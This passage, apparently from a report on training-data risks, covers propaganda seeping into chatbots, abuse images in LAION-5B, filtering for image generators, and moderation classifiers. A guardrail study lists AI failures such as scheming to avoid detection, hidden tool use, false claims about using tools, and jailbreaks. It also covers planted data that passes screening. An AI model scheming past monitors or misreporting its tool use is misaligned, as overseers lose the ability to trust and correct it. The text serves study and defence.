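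Research from 2026 largely supports that view. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and recommends keeping a high share of real data. It adds that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse. This is easier to reconcile with the 2024 reply if collapse means any increase in error, the strictest definition and one that *Context Collapse* (2026) also lists. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that carefully selected synthetic data can even improve a model. Deliberately rewriting harmful pages depends on this, but text that a crawler happens to collect has not been selected in this way.

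The damage may also be uneven. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning on synthetic data could strengthen the skills a model already had and weaken those it had barely learned. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that small languages and marginalised viewpoints are most at risk because generated text can easily exceed the little human-written text they have. A sudden breakdown of commercial models looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older data. A gradual loss of rare material is more plausible, and an average score on a general test could hide this loss.

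### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web. It has 150 domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the sites mostly repurpose material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels.

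Russia is not the only country involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred pro-Israel "reports" in nine days.

Machine-generated, propagandistic or planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through a live search that adds it to the prompt, as happened with Grok 4 and the "MechaHitler" meme. An operator can block a site from search results within minutes, but removing text the model has learned is much harder.

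#### Audits with large and small effects

Audits have produced widely different estimates of how often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. In an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported a high rate in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a low rate a few weeks later. In July 2026 the think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises the results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found the highest rate of all, and Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe by far the largest audit in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*.

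| Audit | Size | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 chatbots | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 answers, 4 chatbots | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | 5% |
| Demos | 3,000 answers, 5 models | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | 256 answers, 2 models | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |
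| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 answers, 5 models | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. GDI chose data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds little except propaganda. In the 416-answer audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Greene and Shapiro found the lowest rates for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. The high figures therefore indicate how chatbots handle obscure stories that mainly propagandists cover, and the low ones are closer to what a typical user would see.

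The audits also count different things. Critics of the NewsGuard audit object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and that it mixed up claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The 416-answer audit is also weak because all its answers come from just 13 questions.

That audit attributes most of the citations to data voids rather than deliberate manipulation. But the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else covers. In the Demos audit, a Mistral model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the Russian organisation as its source.

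These results are weak evidence about training data, because many of the chatbots could search the web. Asking the same questions with search switched off would show how much the models had learned.

#### Propaganda in the training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for propaganda. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in a single crawl, but it could matter on subjects that few other pages discuss. DFRLab says the material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it could not test this because the training data for the model it examined, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023.

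DFRLab found that Llama could reproduce a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or each page may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it.

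The evidence is stronger for Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. It found long shared passages in 1.64% of the corpus documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

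The team then tested the effect by further pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled articles on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter. However, Llama 2 had seen little Chinese, and the same articles would probably have less influence in a corpus with plenty of it. The measure also doesn't show how much more favourable the answers became.

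Waight and colleagues found a matching pattern in commercial chatbots. When they asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to this. Still, a user who asks in Chinese may get the state's view with no indication of its source.

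### Planted documents and defences

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that nearly the same small number of planted documents can affect models of different sizes, so a larger corpus does not necessarily reduce the danger.

Screening content is not a complete defence either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

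Developers need to know where their text came from. A source record stores each document's address, collection date and processing history. If a site later turns out to belong to a propaganda network, the developer can use these records to find its pages, remove them from the next corpus and check which models trained on them. Recording a text's origin at collection is far easier than working it out afterwards, as the error rates of AI detectors show.

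Source records also make blocklists possible. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data for a model of European languages. But only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state media came from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of those domains would miss the rest.

Removing duplicates across sites catches some of these copies. It would also have reduced the 17 archived copies of the RT article to one, if the developer had compared documents across snapshots and not just within each one. Paraphrases would still get through, and language models make them easy to produce.

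Limiting the number of pages from each source reduces the influence of any one publisher. If the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles were spread evenly over its 150 domains, each would have 24,000, and a limit of 1,000 pages per domain would exclude about 96% of them. The same limit would exclude most of Wikipedia, so the developer has to make exceptions for trusted sources. A limit works better when applied to owners instead of domains, which again requires good records.

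Dated snapshots of the web preserve text from before the spread of chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that a commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. These snapshots can supply the original data that limits model collapse, and comparing them with later ones can reveal a sudden surge of text from one site. But they contain nothing about recent events, so developers still have to add new pages. Taking new pages only from the web's most central sites would reduce AI text, but it would also exclude the small businesses, local groups and personal sites that make up most of the web.

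## Training data for image generators

An image generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training data, so it may still produce harmful pictures even if developers delete every harmful picture from that data. Curation helps even less when a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks the system to alter it, as many users of Grok did in early 2026.

### How a generator learns from captioned pictures

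Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image generators, has three parts. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand it again. The third part, a denoising network, does the drawing. During training, software adds random noise to a compressed picture, and the network has to estimate that noise with the caption as a clue. Training minimises

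L = average of (noise added − noise estimated from the noisy picture and its caption)²

To generate a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

Training pushes an image generator, like a language model, towards the frequencies in its data. If most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, it will mostly draw women when a user asks for a nurse. Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse a text encoder and autoencoder that somebody else trained. Those parts may have been trained on pictures and captions that the developer's own filters would have removed.

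### Finding the pictures to remove

The most reliable way to find child sexual abuse images in training data is to compare each picture's hash with those of known images. Child protection organisations keep hashes of confirmed images, so a developer can check a picture without anyone looking at it. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash, such as those Microsoft's PhotoDNA service uses, can also match slightly altered copies. Neither will find an image that no organisation has recorded.

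Developers use classifiers to detect nudity and violence in general because no list could cover them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built classifiers for its 2022 image generator. Staff defined each category and collected a few hundred pictures that did and did not belong to it. People then labelled more pictures in rounds, concentrating on those the classifier had flagged and those that resembled violent or sexual pictures it had missed. Most of the flagged pictures were harmless, and labelling them trained the classifier to raise fewer false alarms.

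OpenAI set its filter thresholds to catch nearly all explicit or violent images, because adding images later is much easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. To test the filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When prompted for explicit or violent content, the copy trained on filtered data generally produced less of it, though OpenAI gives no figures.

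Caption rules and face detection can help find pictures of particular subjects, such as children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways to find pictures of children in two datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face. The table shows the method that found the most in each group.

| What the method examined | CC3M: children found | CC3M: false alarms | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: false alarms |
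|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions alone are a poor way to find images of children because many don't mention the child. The best method for CC3M flags an image if a vision model detects a child or the caption matches a word list. Like Dolma 3's address lists, this list matches parts of words, so "brat" matches "celebration", which helps explain the false-alarm rate of 35%.

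The best method removes 93.9% of pictures of children, which is not enough for a large dataset. About 7% of the pictures in CC3M show children. At that rate, a billion pictures would include about 70 million of children, and the method would leave over 4 million of them in the dataset.

Developers also remove near-duplicates, partly to protect people's privacy. OpenAI found that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images exactly, and that all of these images had many near-copies in the dataset. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. When the company repeated its test with 50,000 prompts on a model trained on the reduced dataset, it found no copied images. Human raters also slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

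### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION built from Common Crawl, contains about 5.85 billion links to pictures, with their captions. LAION stressed in its own defence that the dataset does not contain the pictures themselves, but anyone who trains a model on it has to download them. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, reported that the LAION-5B dataset included many hundreds of known child abuse images. He published the finding in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. People had suspected the problem for some time, but searching for such images is illegal.

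In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about how the team stayed within the law. The team sent links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and fingerprinted the pictures, so the researchers never downloaded or saw them. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully look at the images and rule out false matches. The team also searched for pictures similar to the confirmed ones and had PhotoDNA scan those. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn picked out likely abuse images that were not yet on any list, and the Canadian centre checked these too. The team also compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

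Outside experts confirmed 1,008 images. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so developers who had downloaded the dataset earlier probably had more. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team found.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with a machine-learning model and a set of keywords. Thiel said some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model hardly learns. LAION could have removed every known illegal image while building the dataset by using hash lists from a child safety organisation. 404 Media found messages on LAION's public chat server showing that its leaders knew such images might be in their datasets.

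The confirmed abuse images made up 0.000017% of the dataset, so they may have contributed little to what the models could generate. Thiel also blamed the decision to train early versions of Stable Diffusion on both pictures of children and adult sexual material. Abuse images in a dataset are a serious problem whatever their effect on a model, because every copy harms the child in it again and possessing one can be a crime.

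### The cleaned release and later practice

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. Publishing a corrected version was difficult because anyone could have compared it with the original to get a list of links to abuse images. LAION solved this by removing a much larger number of other links at the same time.

The new version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. LAION (2024) reports that 2,236 links matched either Thiel's own list or one of more than 16 million hashes from Canadian and British child protection organisations. The standard version also leaves out about 65 million pairs with high nudity scores and suspicious words in their captions. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most of the pornography. LAION also deleted links to photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information.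 Researchers must state their affiliation before downloading either version.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes higher estimates, but this is true only of images the organisations already knew about. LAION matched exact hashes, which miss altered copies and unrecorded images, so the real number could be higher.

LAION now advises anyone who builds a dataset from the web to obtain such hash lists, since its own investigation showed that filters alone were unreliable. LAION also matches pictures against hashes it computed in early 2023, in case somebody has replaced the picture behind a link after LAION checked it.

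Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI, Meta and Google pledged to follow recommendations from Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human, which include removing images of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies have done so. Thiel suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and noted that he could examine LAION-5B only because it was open.

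Cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new release but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion remained easily accessible until the company Runway ML took it down that week. Thiel estimated that people had already built thousands of other models from it.

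### When a filter removes more women than men

Harm filters for text can remove more writing by some groups than by others, and image filters can likewise remove more pictures of some groups. Given the prompt "a ceo", OpenAI's unfiltered GLIDE model produced more images of men than of women, and the model trained on filtered data produced images almost only of men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests this happened because pictures of women on the web are more often sexualised and because the classifiers may have been biased.

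Suppose that a dataset has 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, and that a filter removes 20 of the women and 5 of the men. A developer can restore the balance by giving each remaining picture a weight:

weight = group's share before filtering ÷ group's share after filtering

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| After filtering | 30 (40%) | 45 (60%) |
| Weight | 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25 | 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83 |
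| Weighted total | 37.5 (50%) | 37.5 (50%) |

During training, software multiplies each picture's loss by its weight, so a picture of a woman counts one and a half times as much as a picture of a man.

OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the picture's weight. This meant it did not have to sort its pictures into groups by hand. In the example, a classifier that used only a person's sex would give a picture of a woman a 55.6% chance of being from the unfiltered dataset, and 55.6 ÷ 44.4 is again 1.25. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because one that had learned exactly what the filter removes would give every remaining picture the same weight and so would not correct the imbalance.

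With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. However, the weights only undo the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women as chief executives, and the weights push the new model back towards that. The weights also cannot restore lost variety. If the 20 deleted pictures included every woman swimming, the model will not learn what a woman swimming looks like from the other 30, however heavily they are weighted.

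### Combining harmless concepts

An image generator trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. It can also combine two separately harmless concepts into a harmful picture, much as text models can infer deleted facts from the text that remains. This is why child safety organisations want developers to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in training data, in addition to deleting abuse images.

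One way to reduce harmful outputs is to delete all pictures of people from the training data. Nichol and colleagues tried this, and afterwards they could not get their model to draw people. This prevents a lot of harm, but few users would want a generator that can't draw people.

Creţu and colleagues tested the narrower approach of removing only pictures of children. They trained generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. The filter was meant to stop the model from drawing a child wearing glasses even though it had learned about glasses from pictures of adults. Human raters judged the results.

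If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A 95% chance of at least one success would take between 7 and 12 attempts with the filtered models, only a few more than with the unfiltered ones. If twelve attempts are needed, each has about a 22% chance of success, so the filter was a minor obstacle. However, the children in the filtered models' images looked about 15 years old on average, compared with 7 or 8 without filtering.

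Brief fine-tuning mostly removed this obstacle. The LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the CC3M model needed one more. Filtering also made no significant difference when the team trained the models to depict particular children from a few photographs.

These failures might have been due to pictures the filter missed, so the team also simulated a perfect filter. They asked a version of Stable Diffusion for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures correctly showed it wearing glasses. Perfect filtering can therefore work on a closed service that does not let customers fine-tune the model, but it cannot protect a model that people can download. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering dangerous biology out of training text held up much better against fine-tuning,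 probably because a character's appearance is far easier to learn than a body of technical knowledge.

The filter also had side effects. In at least one of the two datasets, the models trained without images of children were worse at drawing playgrounds, drew older mothers, or made women look more like paintings than photographs. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems in one dataset but caused new ones in the other.

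Using glasses as a stand-in for sexual content is a weakness of the study, since glasses may be easier or harder to combine with children. The team also removed only one of the two concepts, and a developer who removed both children and sexual content might get better protection. But the models were small, and Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective with larger datasets, because more pictures of children would get through and the models would be better at combining concepts.

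### Grok and photographs of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that Grok needed only ordinary photos posted online to make sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

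Removing these people's pictures from the training data would not have protected them, because the users supplied the pictures. The model needed only a general ability to redraw clothes and bodies, which it also uses for harmless edits such as changing the colour of a jacket. Training without nudity would probably have made the results less explicit, but a model can learn about underwear and suggestive poses from ordinary advertising.

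Some plaintiffs blame the training data. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI trains Grok on abusive images the model generated. A separate lawsuit, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging that it released a model trained on explicit material without adequate safeguards. Even if these allegations are true, cleaner data alone would not have stopped people from misusing uploaded photographs.

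An operator has to prevent that while the system is in use. It can check the uploaded photograph, the request and the finished picture, and refuse to sexualise any real person. Staff must build and test these checks. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

#### What the company changed

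X first responded in early January, when its safety account warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The developer, by then called SpaceXSI, later said that it had promptly tightened Grok's protections, which are designed to refuse requests for explicit images of children or real people. In the same statement, it blamed users for deliberately getting round its safeguards (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026).

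The changes do not seem to have worked completely. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. The October 2026 article does not date the findings, so they may predate the further restrictions on Grok that Ofcom, the British media regulator, disclosed that month. X also changed its systems to stop children and users who had not verified their age from seeing pornography.

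#### What regulators did

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X, accusing them of misleading consumers about their safeguards.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

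The EU also amended its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists two examples, safe prompt design and abuse detection, neither of which involves the training data. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

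## Training data for systems that moderate and rank posts

Moderation classifiers and guardrails learn from labelled examples, and feed-ranking models learn from logs of what users did. Both are only a rough guide to harm, because a label reflects a rater's decision under a particular policy, and a click doesn't show whether the user was glad of it afterwards.

### Collecting labelled examples

A moderation classifier can leave a harmful post up or take a harmless one down. Suppose it gives a post a probability p of breaking the rules. The expected cost of removing the post is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal, and the expected cost of leaving it up is p times the cost of a harmful post. Removal is the better choice when

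p > cost of wrongful removal ÷ (cost of wrongful removal + cost of harmful post)

If a platform considers leaving up a death threat nine times as bad as wrongly removing a post, it should remove any post to which its classifier assigns more than a 10% probability of being a threat. If it considers leaving up a mild insult only as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold for insults is 50%. These thresholds work only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which depends on its training examples.

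Labelling starts with a written policy, because raters who have to guess what breaks the rules will label similar posts differently. The developer then has to find enough violations. If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 violations, spread over every kind of abuse. A sample of posts that users have reported, or that an older classifier scored highly, contains many more. But a training set made only of these would leave out violations that both the users and the older classifier miss, so the developer needs some random posts as well.

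Such a training set contains a much larger share of harmful posts than the platform does, which makes the classifier's probabilities too high. The developer can correct them:

real odds = classifier's odds × (odds of harm on the platform ÷ odds of harm in the training set)

If half of the training examples are harmful and the classifier gives a post a 90% probability of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so 11 of every 12 posts with this score are harmless. This correction is approximate because harmless posts that an older classifier scored highly are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

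Raters judge the posts, and their disagreements can reflect real differences between groups as well as mistakes. The most instructive examples are often pairs of very similar posts, such as one that insults somebody and one that quotes the insult to complain about it. People can write these, but language models do it more cheaply. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used language models to make 85,164 labelled conversations in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. One model answered each prompt at a requested level of harmfulness, and a second scored how harmful the answer actually was.

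A classifier that isn't retrained gets worse as language changes. Suppose its recall is 90% and each month 5% of the abuse it can still recognise moves to new code words. After a year its recall is 0.90 × 0.95¹², or 49%. It would still score 90% on a year-old test set, so the developer has to label new posts both to detect the decline and to retrain the classifier.

Labels taken from a platform's own past decisions are free, but they include its mistakes. A harmful post that the old classifier missed would be labeled harmless in the new training set, and a harmless post that was wrongly removed would be labeled harmful if nobody appealed.

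### Dialect bias

Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that some classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. This bias can more than double the harm to users, because many platforms punish repeated violations. Suppose a user writes 500 harmless posts a year and the platform suspends accounts after three removals. If the classifier wrongly removes 0.2% of harmless posts, the user has about an 8% chance of being suspended that year. If it wrongly removes 0.4%, the chance is about 32%.

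Deas and colleagues' tests of newer filters and the June 2026 audit of guardrails suggest that bias against minorities persists. Both studies used web text, so they are only indirect evidence about how platforms now treat posts.

### Guardrails and unfamiliar failures

Developers often respond to a missed kind of harm by adding examples of it, and hope that a diverse enough training set will also cover harms nobody has thought of. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does. Commercial guardrails have already been trained on most known failures, so the team trained its own on the 85,164 conversations, from which seven kinds of failure were deliberately left out. The team then set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

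A guardrail with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of cases involving familiar kinds of harm, but an average of 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. (The study's average of 38.8% includes the familiar kinds.) It caught 83% of answers that try to control the user, 46% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards), and none of the insecure code.

To test the effect of diversity, the team added some of the missing kinds of failure to the training data. For each kind, it trained one guardrail with only that kind added and another with all the other kinds added. The second column below gives the recall with the original data. The third counts a conversation as caught if it was flagged by any of the six guardrails trained with a single kind other than the one being tested. The last gives the recall of one guardrail trained with all six of those kinds. These figures are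 for a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters.

| Failure in the test | Original data | Any of six guardrails with one addition each | One guardrail with all six additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 27.4% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| False claims about using a tool | 0.1% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Hidden use of tools | 0.0% | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 14.4% | 36.1% | 70.2% |
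| Extreme flattery | 35.8% | 49.7% | 42.7% |

If diversity helps on its own, the last column should be higher than the third. It is clearly higher for scheming and hidden tool use, but lower for three of the other failures. Feng and colleagues found similarly uneven results in other models, with more diverse data sometimes making recall worse. They advise developers not to rely on diversity alone.

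The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of diverse data, though, because each of the six guardrails may flag 1% of harmless conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guardrail is limited to 1%. The single guardrail also did better than the one with the original data in every row. Broader data seems to help most when it includes something similar to the new failure, as with the two kinds of deception about tools. Recall stayed near zero for insecure code, which resembles nothing else in the set. Developers can't count on their training data including something similar to the next new harm.

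#### Detecting what is unusual

The team's remedy was to add a detector that checks only whether a conversation looks unlike the training data. One version measures how far the guardrail's internal numbers for a conversation are from their usual values for safe ones, and another measures perplexity. Adding both to the 9-billion-parameter guardrail raised its average recall on the unfamiliar failures from 31% to 39%. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guardrail with both detectors did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter one with neither.

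But unusual conversations are often harmless. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guardrail with the first detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding only 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's data cut this to 7.6% without lowering recall on the failures. So a small amount of diverse data can prevent many false alarms if the developer knows which group is missing. Until that data is added, speakers of small languages and minority dialects are the people most likely to suffer on a platform.

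The guardrail without a detector flagged none of the Swahili conversations. This may not mean it works well in Swahili, because the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, and a guardrail that cannot process Swahili might also flag nothing. The study also covers chatbot failures, which differ from abusive posts in many ways, but a moderation classifier faces the same problem whenever a new scam or code word appears.

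### What safety companies lack

Many platforms buy moderation tools from specialist companies. The *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026), for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examined what training data these companies lack. The review draws on 13 interviews, nine survey responses and more than 55 published reports, which is enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they are. Companies that want cheaper data also have a reason to stress the shortage.

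The companies said they now need better data more than they need larger amounts of it. Language models can sort content after seeing only a few examples, but developers still need consistently labelled, representative data to train and test their tools. They particularly lack datasets that combine text, sound, images and video. One interviewee said that models could in principle detect grooming but that the data to train them was not available. Companies also want real-time data.

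Good training data for image moderation includes low-quality images. Harmful images are often blurred, badly lit or low in resolution, so a classifier trained only on clear ones will do worse on a real platform. By contrast, the filters used to prepare training data for image generators such as *Lens* remove low-quality images.

Large platforms have the most relevant training data but treat it as a competitive asset. Contracts and data protection law often stop a safety company from pooling data from different clients. Even when companies can share data, their labels may not match because they classify harms differently. One company building a tool to protect children had to pay to license adult content as training data. Some start-ups have given up child protection for more profitable work, such as protecting brands.

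Synthetic data can fill some of the gaps, but interviewees complained that it is often "too perfect". To reduce false alarms, SafeToNet, a British company, adds blur, poor lighting and the look of a cheap camera to the harmless images it generates. It has safeguards against accidentally generating child abuse images, a risk that worries many in the industry. Companies also share results instead of training data. One can send a picture to another's classifier and get back a judgement, or match it against a child protection organisation's hash list.

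### What a feed-ranking model learns from its logs

Feed-ranking models have plenty of training data, because the platform logs what users do with every post it shows them. From these logs, the model learns to predict the probability that a user will take each action on a post. The post's score is the weighted sum of those probabilities, with weights chosen by people at the company. Better data can therefore fix wrong predictions that cause a feed to promote harmful posts, but not weights that give some actions too much influence.

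X's ranker now predicts 15 user actions. In April 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter, it predicted ten, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). One of the ten was staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, which a user might do out of interest or disgust, or because they were interrupted.

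#### Position bias

Users see the top of a feed more often than the bottom, so a post's clicks depend partly on where the platform put it. Suppose post A gets 90 clicks from 1,000 showings in a slot that users see 90% of the time. Post B gets 45 clicks from 1,000 showings in a slot that they see 30% of the time. Judged by clicks, A looks twice as interesting. But

clicks ÷ showings = P(user sees the slot) × P(user clicks after seeing the post)

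so the second probability is 0.09 ÷ 0.90 = 10% for A and 0.045 ÷ 0.30 = 15% for B. The better post was in the worse slot.

A developer can correct the training data for a post's position by dividing each click by the probability that users see the post's slot. If users see post A's slot 90% of the time and post B's slot 30% of the time, A's 90 clicks count as 100 and B's 45 count as 150. To estimate how often users see each slot, the platform can put the same posts in different slots for a small, random group of users. If a post gets three times as many clicks in the top slot as in a lower one, users probably see the top slot three times as often.

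The correction makes the data noisier, because a few clicks in a low slot carry a lot of weight. With 1,000 showings each, the standard errors are about 1.0 percentage point for A and 2.2 for B, so the 5-point gap is only about twice its standard error. The method also assumes that people who scroll down to B are like those who stop at A. If they click more on everything, the 15% estimate for B is too high.

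#### Feedback loops

A ranker's decisions affect the data it later learns from. Suppose posts A and B each have a 10% chance of a click once somebody sees them, but A happens to start in the top slot, where more people see it. After 1,000 showings, A has 90 clicks and B has 30. A model that ignores position rates A as three times as interesting and leaves it at the top, where it keeps getting more clicks, so the chance starting order becomes permanent.

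Dividing each post's clicks by its probability of being seen would give both posts 10% and break the loop. This correction doesn't work for posts the platform never shows, because they have no clicks to correct. The platform can learn about those posts only by showing some of them at random, which gives some users a slightly worse feed.

People also adapt to the ranker. If angry posts reach more readers, some writers will post more of them, and the next model's training data will contain more anger. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this loop mathematically to study how ranking by popularity affects engagement, misinformation and polarisation. Milli and colleagues add that users tend to follow accounts they have seen in their feeds. The ranker therefore gradually changes even a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

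### Engagement as a label for value

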